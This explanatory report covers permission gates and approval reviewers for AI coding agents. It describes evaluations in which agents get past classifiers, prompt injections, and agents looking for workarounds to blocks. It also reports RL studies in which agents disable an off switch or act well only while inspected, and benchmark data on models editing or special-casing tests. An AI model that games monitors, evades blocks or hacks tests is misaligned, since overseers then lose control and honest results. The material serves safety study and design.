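In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission for it. For instance, it might have treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push the user never mentioned. Anthropic tried changing the instructions to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

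People also find it hard to judge whether a user has authorized an action. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged this for 106 changes made in simulated office tasks and reached no clear majority on 28. This suggests that no gate can get every case right unless the user says more.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review decides

Codex runs most commands inside its sandbox without asking for approval. With Auto-review, a second agent approves or denies only the requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as a network connection or a write outside the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer and gives the main agent no extra permissions.

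This reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It reads the main agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It could therefore find out who owns job 123. But reading those messages and results also gives a persuasive agent, or text injected into a tool's output, a way to influence the decision.

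Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This implies a false alarm rate of at most 0.9%, and perhaps less, since tired users may have approved some requests that deserved a refusal. It also denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions, compared with auto mode's 83% on real ones. The two companies used different cases, so these figures don't show which gate is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the researchers don't expect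 this kind of system to give firm guarantees.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

The error rates so far come from companies testing their own products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. The 128 requests were to delete old git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. Each had a definite right answer, and the agent had to leave very similar items alone. For example, it might have to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a queue with another job of almost the same name. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake.

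The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 exceeded what the request authorized, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

Some of these never reached the classifier. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing project files, which auto mode does not check, so all 51 unauthorized edits went through. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often removed the object's entry from a project file instead, with no intent to evade the gate.

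The classifier also made many errors on the actions it did judge. It allowed 64 of 91 unauthorized actions (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 authorized ones (32%). The agent safely completed 32.8% of the tasks with auto mode, compared with 29.7% without any gate.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of 17%, because Ji, Li and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Their simulated environments also kept important records in project files, which probably made harmful file edits more common than in most projects. They ran each request only once, with one model, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026.

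The misses are unsurprising, however, because auto mode's classifier can't read tool results and so often can't learn which of two similar jobs belongs to the user. It seems to rely partly on how sweeping a command looks. It missed a smaller share of unauthorized actions when requests covered many items, although differences between the tasks explain some of this. The shop's manager could easily ask the agent to cancel this morning's duplicate orders. If one customer really did want two identical lamps, the command to cancel the second order will look ordinary.

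### Commands that hide their effects

An approval gate that checks only the text of a command can't determine what the command will do. For example, "make clean" runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean", which may delete only temporary build files or may delete the source code and its entire history.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested gates on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without a gate. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's product.

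Their own system, Caper, tries each command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. With Caper, only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of their harmless counterparts. The same reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because it had to predict what the tool would do. Reviewing took about three seconds with or without the report, and the trial run added roughly half a second to an approved command.

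Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for instance with a tool that is harmless during the trial and does damage later. The method is also much better suited to destructive actions than to external ones. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back an email, so it blocks the connection needed to send one and reports only that the command tried to connect.

In a check for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the user's message contained the instruction to make that call. This is mostly how the soft rules are meant to work, but it leaves little protection for a user who is tricked into pasting a harmful prompt, as happened in Anthropic's internal exercise in February. The hard rule against sending private data out might stop that particular attack, since the user's consent doesn't override that rule.

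The evidence on whether auto mode stops prompt injection is mixed. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off. The models resisted nearly all attempts without the gate, so the result is mainly evidence about the models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, a security researcher reported getting past auto mode in most of a small number of runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

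Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier more directly by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks Anthropic had never received.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic measured on real work, auto mode would miss about 2 of the dangerous actions (17%) and block about 40 of the harmless ones (0.4%). The table applies other published rates to the same actions.

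| Gate | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 10 | 0 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 8.6 | Unknown |
| Auto mode, fast pass alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto-review with a sandbox | 1.0 | 6 |

The Auto-review row assumes that all 10 dangerous actions need to leave the sandbox, and that 7.2% of the harmless ones do, as in OpenAI's snapshot. It has few false alarms mainly because most harmless actions stay in the sandbox and never reach the reviewer. A dangerous action inside the workspace wouldn't reach the reviewer either.

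Auto mode's second stage lets through about one more dangerous action but avoids roughly 800 false alarms. Most developers would probably accept that trade, since they might otherwise switch the gate off. But even with both stages, only about 8 of the 48 blocked actions are dangerous. A user who reviews the blocked actions will see that most of them were safe, and may start to overrule the gate without much thought.

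If the errors are independent, there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the 10 gets through. Like a better model, the gate reduces the expected loss but leaves the blast radius unchanged. In the earlier database example, a gate that missed 17% of the deletions would cut the expected loss from $500 per task to $85.

Suppose all 10 dangerous actions are attempts to change the customer database with a password the agent found. If the shop had kept the password where the agent couldn't reach or use it, all 10 would fail, even if nobody recognized the danger. But if 30 of the harmless actions also needed to change the database, this enforced limit would block all 30, while auto mode would allow nearly all of them at its usual rate. An enforced limit is the better choice for a resource the agent rarely needs. A gate makes more sense when the agent needs the resource often and no simple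 rule can separate good uses from bad ones.

A model-based gate is stronger than a stated limit because the harness enforces refusals that the agent can't override, but it still depends on another model's judgment, which makes it weaker than an ordinary enforced limit. Anthropic tells administrators to use deny rules instead of the classifier for actions that must never run.

Fixed rules can miss an action if the agent writes the command differently. A user can write an ask rule that forces a prompt for any command beginning with "git push", and the rule still applies in auto mode. But git also accepts a folder name between those two words, and a command written that way doesn't match the rule. A team that wants to prevent force-pushes to its main branch can set the git server to refuse them, however the command is written.

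### When a person should decide

The argument for model-based gates depends mostly on what they replace. A gate that catches 83% of overeager actions greatly helps developers who have switched off permission checks or who click "approve" by reflex. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

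The company's own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but they faced a stream of routine prompts. A team that held only production changes for approval might see two a day. None of these studies measured people under such conditions, but the 39% rejection rate for plans and the results of Yan's experiment give some reason to think they would do better. A person may also know things that no classifier has access to, such as that a sale starts tonight or that a table which looks unused holds last year's orders.

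The shop has to keep these prompts rare if it wants people to read them. A sandbox can remove most routine ones (it cut prompts by 84% at Anthropic), and a model-based gate can handle much of the rest. OpenAI similarly advises users to make narrow changes to the sandbox if its reviewer gets too many mundane requests, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. The shop could then run auto mode for ordinary work and add ask rules for deployments and database changes.

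The prompt also has to describe what the command will do. A developer can judge almost nothing from "Run python3 migrate.py", but would have an obvious reason to refuse if the prompt read "This will delete three tables containing 41,000 orders, and the newest backup is from Sunday." A trial run like Caper's could provide much of that information for a local database, though not for a service on someone else's servers.

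An approval gate in the harness applies only to agents that run in that harness. At PocketOS, a confirmation prompt in Cursor might have stopped the deletion, but the same token would have worked from any other tool. If Railway had required confirmation, the check would have applied to every agent and script with the token. A person would have to give that confirmation, because an agent could otherwise confirm its own request.

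## The argument that permissions change the problem being solved

An engineer usually adds a sandbox or an approval gate to limit the damage an agent can do, but either one may also change what the agent tries to do. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A decision problem consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the effects of those actions, and a measure of success.
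2. Permissions determine which actions are available to an agent.
3. The best plan depends on which actions are available, and so does the reasoning needed to find it.

If the premises are true, two agents with the same model and the same request can face different problems because their permissions differ. Changing the permissions can change the best plan, but many changes won't. Even when the best plan changes, the model may fail to find the new one, or may choose a plan by some criterion other than the measure of success.

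The second premise looks the weakest. When a harness blocks a tool call, the model can still request it, receive a rejection message and carry on. So a block might only replace the original problem with that of getting past the block. A more exact definition of a decision problem makes this objection easier to assess.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward R(s, a) measures success at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

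A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ….

Permissions limit A(s), the set of actions available to the agent in state s. A(s) includes a database reset only after the shop's developer approves it. So an approval gate gives the agent a way to move from a state with fewer available actions to one with more.

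The best achievable value in a state, V(s), is the maximum over all a in A(s) of

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Withdrawing a permission removes a candidate from this maximum, so the best achievable score can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise. It stays the same if some best plan never used the permission. Since V(s′) depends on the actions available later, losing a permission can also change the agent's first step. An agent that will never be able to publish code has no reason to start by preparing a release.

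*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) already describes language-model agents this way, using a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state. In this model, the agent can write text, which doesn't change the outside world, or use tools, which can fetch information or change things. The shop's agent sees the files it opens and the output of its commands, but it may have no way to see whether customers are using a database. Permission to read therefore affects both which actions the agent can take and what it knows when it chooses the next one.

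### Three ways to make the tests pass

Suppose the shop's discount tests are failing, and the agent's score is the probability that they pass when it finishes. It gets one attempt and has three plans. It can edit the tests to match the faulty code, which scores 1.0. It can reset the customer database that the tests read, which scores 0.9 because old discount records are probably interfering with the tests. Or it can repair the code, which is harder and scores 0.7. The numbers are invented, but the order seems realistic, since changing a test is often easier than finding a bug.

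The shop now removes the first two permissions in turn.

| What the agent may do | Best plan | Score | What the shop gets |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Edit tests, reset the database, repair code | Edit the tests | 1.0 | Wrong discounts, and tests that no longer detect them |
| Reset the database, repair code | Reset the database | 0.9 | Tests that probably pass, and no customer orders |
| Repair code | Repair the code | 0.7 | Correct discounts, 70% of the time |

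Removing each permission lowers the agent's best score, but the shop would want only the result in the final row, because the score measures only whether the tests pass. If it had also measured whether discounts worked and orders stayed intact, repair would have been the best plan from the start, and removing the other two permissions would not have changed the plan. In this example, then, restricting permissions makes up for an incomplete measure of success. It would take experiments to find out whether real agents edit tests when they can.

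The effect of removing a permission also depends on which others remain. If the shop had removed only the database permission, the agent's best plan would still have been to edit the tests. An engineer who compared the agent's behaviour before and after might wrongly conclude that permissions don't affect behaviour, when the change had only removed an option the agent was not going to use. The change would still have reduced the blast radius.

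Removing access can also make the right plan less likely to succeed. If the shop hid the test files completely, the agent could not see which discounts the tests expect, and its chance of a successful repair might drop from 0.7 to 0.4. Repair would still be the best plan, but it would be worth less to the shop. Making the test files read-only avoids this.

### When asking is worth the delay

Suppose the agent cannot edit the tests or reset the database, but it can ask the developer for the reset. The developer grants half of these requests, and the agent repairs the code if the developer refuses. Asking scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, minus a penalty for the delay. Repairing the code immediately scores 0.7, so asking is better only if the penalty is less than 0.1.

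More generally, if the developer grants a fraction p of requests and the delay lowers the score by c, asking scores 0.7 + 0.2p − c. This beats repair when c is less than 0.2p. If the developer refuses nine requests in ten, asking is worthwhile only if c is less than 0.02. When c is larger than that, the agent should make the repair, which may be what the developer wants.

With free access to the reset, the agent would never have asked, because asking could only delay or prevent it. The gate makes asking worth considering, and the person asked may know that the database is live.

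However, the gate does not correct the score. An agent that aims only to pass the tests still favors approval over refusal, and it may be able to influence p. If a more persuasive request raises the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of asking rises by 0.08, even if the request is more persuasive because it omits that the database contains real orders. This is one reason to give the reviewer information that doesn't come from the agent.

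### What becomes worth reasoning about

Removing permissions can also leave the agent with fewer judgments to make. If it can change only the code, it doesn't need to decide whether the database is a test copy or whether the developer would object to resetting it, though it may still have reason to report a faulty test.

There is some evidence that a model's tools affect what it thinks about. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol seven repair tasks with instructions not to touch the tests, plus a forged message granting permission to do so. With a narrow set of tools, Sol seriously considered the forbidden edit in one of seven runs and never made it. With a full shell and editor, it seriously considered the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. This result is only suggestive, because the samples are tiny and the two sets of tools differed in more than how easy they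 made the edit.

In *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), models answered 1,679 competition-level mathematics problems for which running Python code was helpful but not sufficient. Access to a code interpreter raised their final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points. But the models often gave the program's output in place of an argument, and their reasoning became less coherent the more often they ran code. Their errors also shifted from arithmetic towards faulty logic and assumptions. Access to the tool changed which parts of a problem the models worked through, as well as how many problems they got right.

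A third experiment added a tool that the best plan did not need. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. The models answered 98.2% correctly with no tool, but 63.5% when they were offered a related tool that could not answer the question, such as one for looking up astronomical data. In an MDP, an extra action can't reduce the best achievable score, because the agent can ignore it.

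Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of correct answers dropped from 99.4% to 23.4% when it had a tool available, even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so needless calls can't explain most of the drop. The model could identify an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have inferred from the tool that its job was limited to weather.

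A short instruction that the tools were optional recovered most of the lost answers, but it also made some models less likely to use a tool when one was needed. Two of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast, were almost unaffected even without it. Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition and tested no models from after 2025, so the size of the effect may be different for current models.

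This result supports the claim that available actions change behaviour, but it weakens the argument from best plans. Four of the models did much worse even though the best plan was the same with and without the tool. An engineer therefore can't predict the effect of a permission just by calculating which plan scores highest. The permission may also affect what the model believes about the task.

### Instructions and projections

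A stated limit leaves all three of the agent's plans available and adds text for the model to weigh. This can be represented by subtracting a penalty d from the score of any plan that breaks the instruction. If the developer writes "do not edit the tests or reset the database", editing the tests scores 1.0 − d and resetting the database scores 0.9 − d, while repair still scores 0.7. Repair becomes the best plan only if d is greater than 0.3. If d is 0.1, editing the tests is still best. If software removes both actions, repair is the only one of the three plans left, whatever the value of d.

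The value of d also varies between models and with the position of the instruction. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measured how often models broke rules in realistic work tasks. The model gpt-oss-120b broke 12.9% of rules stated by the user and 64.9% of those placed in an internal document, perhaps partly because it sometimes acted before reading the document. GLM 5.3 broke none of the user's rules and 0.5% of those in the document. So a stated limit can work very well with one model and badly with another, and the person who writes it may not know in advance how well it will work.

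*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) expresses the difference between instruction and enforcement mathematically. It represents a proposal as a list of ones and zeros, one for each possible action, and a permission policy as a matrix that keeps the permitted entries and sets the others to zero. If the shop's actions are repairing code, editing tests and resetting the database, in that order, and the policy permits only the first, then a proposal to repair code and edit the tests is (1, 1, 0), and the policy turns it into (1, 0, 0). Applying the policy again changes nothing, which makes it a projection in the mathematical sense. An instruction may make the model less likely to propose editing the tests, but it does not set that entry to zero, so the edit remains possible.

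The tests used two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In one test, the user allowed the agent to create a support ticket, but a tool's output contained an instruction to send an external email instead. With no defence, the models chose the email in 15 of 16 cases. Marking the tool's output as untrusted data reduced this to 11. When software removed the name of the forbidden tool from the output before the model read it, the number fell to zero. In another test, about leaking a different customer's secret, the same kind of marking increased leaks from 3 of 16 cases to 9.

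The test counted only exact matches with a name that the model could no longer see, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. Much larger models would probably also respond better to the markings. The experiment illustrates the two approaches better than it measures how well either works.

Hiding an option does not enforce a limit by itself, since the model might think of the option unprompted. Alpay and Alpay therefore add a check after the model has made its proposal. Let q be the probability that the forbidden option stays visible, δ the probability that the model proposes it even when it is hidden, and r the probability that the final check misses a forbidden proposal. The chance that the forbidden action happens is then at most

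r × (q + (1 − q)δ).

If q is 10%, δ is 2% and r is 1%, the chance is at most about 0.12%. If the only safeguard is an instruction, q and r are both 1, so the formula puts no useful limit on the risk, which depends entirely on the model's behaviour. If a final check never misses, r is 0, so the risk is also 0 however badly the model behaves.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, makes a similar distinction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) separates masking, where the agent can choose only from safe actions, from replacement, where the agent can propose any action and software substitutes a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. Claude Code does something close to masking when it hides a tool that the user has denied. A rule that blocks certain shell commands is closer to replacement, because the model can still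 write the command, but the harness returns a rejection message instead of the result.

When an agent chooses between separate actions, masking sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to 100%. Suppose the shop's agent would edit the tests 50% of the time, reset the database 30% and repair the code 20%. If the shop masks only test edits, the chance of a repair doubles to 40%, but the chance of a reset, which wipes the customer database, also doubles to 60%. Removing one permission can therefore increase the expected loss, even though it can't increase the blast radius. The shop should remove the most damaging options first, or remove them together.

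### A block as a new problem

According to the objection, a block leaves the action in A(s). The model can still send the request, and the block changes only P(s′ | s, a), which now leads to a state with a rejection message in the prompt. The agent has the same goal but now knows that one way to reach it is blocked.

This correctly describes how a harness works, but it doesn't necessarily matter. An action that always fails and takes a little time is never part of a best plan, so the best plan is the same as if the action did not exist. The objection becomes serious when the agent can get the same result another way. For example, the shop may have made the test files read-only but left the agent free to edit the configuration file that lists which tests to run. The agent could then remove the failing tests from the list, and the remaining ones would pass.

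Suppose a search for such a workaround succeeds with probability w and takes effort k, measured in points of score, and the agent repairs the code if the search fails. The expected score for searching first is 1.0 × w + 0.7 × (1 − w) − k, or 0.7 + 0.3w − k. This is higher than the 0.7 for repairing the code immediately if k is less than 0.3w. With a 20% chance of success, the search is worthwhile if k is less than 0.06. An agent that can try dozens of commands in a minute may need much less effort than that.

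The objection therefore holds only if the block leaves open some route to weakened tests. If no sequence of permitted actions leads there, w is zero and the search has no value. When the shop decides what to block, it has to consider the agent's authority, which covers every route to the outcome. A more capable agent may find routes that the shop missed, in which case the block never removed the outcome from the problem.

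An agent might also search for a workaround that does not exist, because it has to estimate w and may overestimate it. The search wouldn't weaken the tests, but it could still do harm, for instance if the agent changed other configuration files. Telling the agent that a boundary is deliberate and that no permitted route crosses it might lower its estimate of w, so stated and enforced limits can support each other.

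The same formula gives a reason to offer an approved route. Asking for the reset improves on repair by 0.2p − c, and searching for a workaround improves on it by 0.3w − k. If the developer grants half of requests and answers quickly (p = 0.5, c = 0.02), asking gains 0.08. A workaround with a 20% chance of success (w = 0.2, k = 0.01) gains 0.05, so asking is the better plan. If the developer always refuses, asking gains nothing and the workaround is better. By this reasoning, a gate that rejects almost every request could encourage the workarounds it is meant to prevent, at least in an agent that only maximizes its score.

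*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes tests of two older open models in a simulated bank with a stated limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to avoid it. In one example, one model refused a request to send $2,000 when it had no tools. With tools and no enforcement, it sent $1,000 twice. With enforcement, it tried to send the full $2,000, and the software blocked the transfer. Across tasks that required some arithmetic first, one of the two models, Llama 3.1, attempted prohibited transfers 82% of the time when the limit was enforced. Enforcement blocked the prohibited transfers but did not make the model choose a permitted plan. A block that checked only the size of each transfer would have missed the split payment.

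### Agents that learn while software changes their actions

The calculations so far assume an agent that knows its options and picks the best one. A trained agent's behavior depends on its learning algorithm, and algorithms differ in how they respond to blocked actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied these differences in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, using an extension of the MDP called the modified-action MDP. In this model, the policy π proposes an action, but a second function, P_A(a | π, s), determines the probability that the environment executes action a. The function can represent a fixed list of forbidden actions, a supervisor who interrupts the agent, or a damaged motor. Because it can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects how the agent would act in other states.

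In an ordinary MDP, the common learning objectives all lead to the same best policies. Langlois and Everitt proved that these objectives can lead to different policies when software modifies the agent's actions.

Q-learning ignores the modification. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards R + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers all actions in the next state, including those the supervisor would block. If the supervisor replaces a forbidden action with a harmless but unrewarding one, Q-learning lowers its estimate of the replacement. Its estimate of the forbidden action stays high, so the agent keeps proposing that action.

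Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of a particular next action instead of the maximum, and it has two versions here. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose next, so it ignores modifications, like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment actually executes next, so its value estimates account for interventions in later steps, but it still chooses its current action as though that action won't be modified.

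Evolution strategies adapt fully to what the supervisor does. They test many slightly different policies and favour those with the highest total reward. That total is the only criterion, and it reflects everything the supervisor does.

This gives an agent two ways to get around a supervisor. It can steer towards situations with less supervision, which at the shop would be like deleting a record through an unguarded project file. It can also change its own behaviour so that the supervisor has no reason to step in, which would be like wording a command so that it looks routine. Agents trained with evolution strategies have an incentive to do both, those trained with Empirical Sarsa have an incentive to do only the first, and those trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa have an incentive to do neither.

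The main experiment used a small artificial environment. An agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1. In reality, completing it properly earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3.

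The table shows what each algorithm had learned by the end of training. Each algorithm learned the same thing in all 100 runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the environment. The last row shows honest behaviour for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
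| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest behaviour | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward: behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning performed very poorly by its own measure because the supervisor kept catching it. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are still arguably preferable here, because their failures make the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor.

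Two further experiments used small grids. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first pressed a button to disable its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa made the mistake of drinking it, because they ignore interference even when they should avoid it.

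An engineer can change this by choosing what the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action the agent proposed and treats the interference as part of the environment's response, it learns to avoid the whisky. By the same logic, it would learn to avoid a supervisor. When a block counts as part of the environment, the agent learns to work around it.

Krasowski and colleagues describe the same choice for systems that replace unsafe actions. Training can credit the proposed action or the executed one, and it can subtract a penalty whenever the safety check replaces an action. In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a drone, the penalty improved training. Their safety checks never approved an unsafe action, so proposing safe actions was the only way to avoid the penalty. If a check makes mistakes, the agent can also avoid the penalty by finding unsafe actions that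 the check wrongly approves. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

### How far this applies to language models

Developers mostly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, a family that Langlois and Everitt barely examined. The survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues covers REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, and its widely used successors PPO and GRPO. These methods run the model on a task and compare its reward with a baseline, roughly the reward expected beforehand. They make the actions the model chose more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

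Langlois and Everitt included REINFORCE in one extra experiment, with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The software tended to execute whichever actions the policy considered unlikely, so a policy did best by favouring the worst action. Evolution strategies learned to do this and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE earned −0.54, slightly less than any other algorithm. Langlois and Everitt note that REINFORCE behaves differently from the other algorithms, but leave an exact explanation to future work. Their results therefore don't directly show how a language model would respond to a block.

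However, the policy-gradient formula gives a reason to expect adaptation. It assumes that the policy chose the action that training makes more or less likely. This assumption fails if software substitutes a different action and training credits the substitute, which may explain REINFORCE's poor result. It holds when the model's own tool call is recorded first and the rejection follows as a result, as in a typical agent's record, because the rejection then counts as part of the environment. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a typical training loop of this kind, in which the environment returns a new observation after each action and a single reward at the end depends on completing the task. If the model gets past a block and completes the task, training makes the steps that got it there more likely, whether they were a workaround or a legitimate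 alternative.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that optimizing Codex to complete the user's task creates the same pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". They give this as a reason to have a separate agent decide on approvals. They also monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and stop the run after repeated denials. In the earlier calculation, stopping the run makes searching for workarounds less worthwhile, because the agent can no longer fall back on a repair.

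This pressure might have little effect, partly because workarounds become more likely only if the model meets blocks during training and sometimes gets past them. If the shop adds a restriction after training, the model's parameters don't change in response. The model can react only by reading the rejection and applying the general habits it has learned, which may include looking for another route or stopping to ask.

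Developers also train models on more than task completion. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI trains Codex to obey its policy even when the user has turned off enforcement. This training acts like the penalty d for breaking an instruction. If it is strong enough, a workaround is no longer the best plan. And the proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa concern small problems in which the algorithm tries every action in every state over and over. A language model can't do this, so it may never discover the workaround that would earn the most reward.

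Developers could add a penalty for every blocked request, as Krasowski and colleagues did for unsafe actions. Suppose training subtracts 0.2 whenever the developer refuses the shop's agent. The developer refuses half the time, so asking for the reset now scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 before accounting for any delay, which is no better than repairing the code. The agent would learn to stop asking, even when the developer would have liked to be asked. Penalizing only attempts to get around a refusal would not discourage honest requests, but someone would first have to detect those attempts.

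## When the agent can change the measure of its own success

In the shop's example, editing the tests was the agent's best plan because its score depended only on whether they passed. Unlike most other permissions, access to the tests lets the agent change the measure of its success as well as the work.

If the agent can't change the shop's original tests, it has to find code that passes them. If it can, it needs only some combination of code and tests in which the code passes, and the easiest way to get one is to leave the code alone and delete the failing tests. Writing better tests doesn't help the shop in that case, because the agent can delete those too.

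Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the person who set the score did not intend. It is older than language models. In a 1998 experiment, a program evolving ways to land an aircraft found an overflow error in the simulator. The program applied a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, and got a perfect score.

Changing a test isn't always reward hacking, since tests can be wrong and developers often ask agents to update them. Researchers differ on what counts as reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden change to the tests, even if the agent's final answer is correct, but doesn't count reading them.

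### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

It can be hard to tell whether an agent that passes an ordinary test suite solved the problem or found a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using tests that contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification fails these tests, so an agent that passes them has cheated.

The researchers started with 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value. In one puzzle, the function should find two numbers between 10 and 20 that meet certain conditions, but the altered test requires three. A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds a copy with a different answer, so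 the same input has to produce two different results. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original fix or the unrepaired code could still pass.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and in the main experiments they could submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. Their instructions, in capital letters, prohibited modifying the tests. If they found a flawed test, they were supposed to stop instead of fitting the code to it. The instructions therefore prohibited every form of cheating, and the ideal cheating rate was zero.

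On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and OpenAI's o3 39%. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%, and the average over all eight models was 38%. The other three models were o4-mini, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. Models cheated less often on the puzzles, where GPT-5's rate on one-off tasks was 2.9%.

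Some agents edited the test. Others special-cased it, adding code that recognized the test's input and returned the answer needed to pass. A few counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. The fourth method was to redefine what "equal" means. In a transcript from the conference version of *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 writes a correct fix, notes that one test contradicts itself, and submits its work without changing the test. After five failures, it wraps the value in a new class that counts as equal to any piece of text, so both contradictory checks pass. This follows the instruction not to edit the tests but breaks the instruction not to bend the code to fit them.

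On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over all four methods. How much a write restriction can achieve therefore depends largely on which methods a model uses.

These rates describe what agents do when honest work cannot succeed, so they don't show how often an agent would cheat on a bug it could fix.

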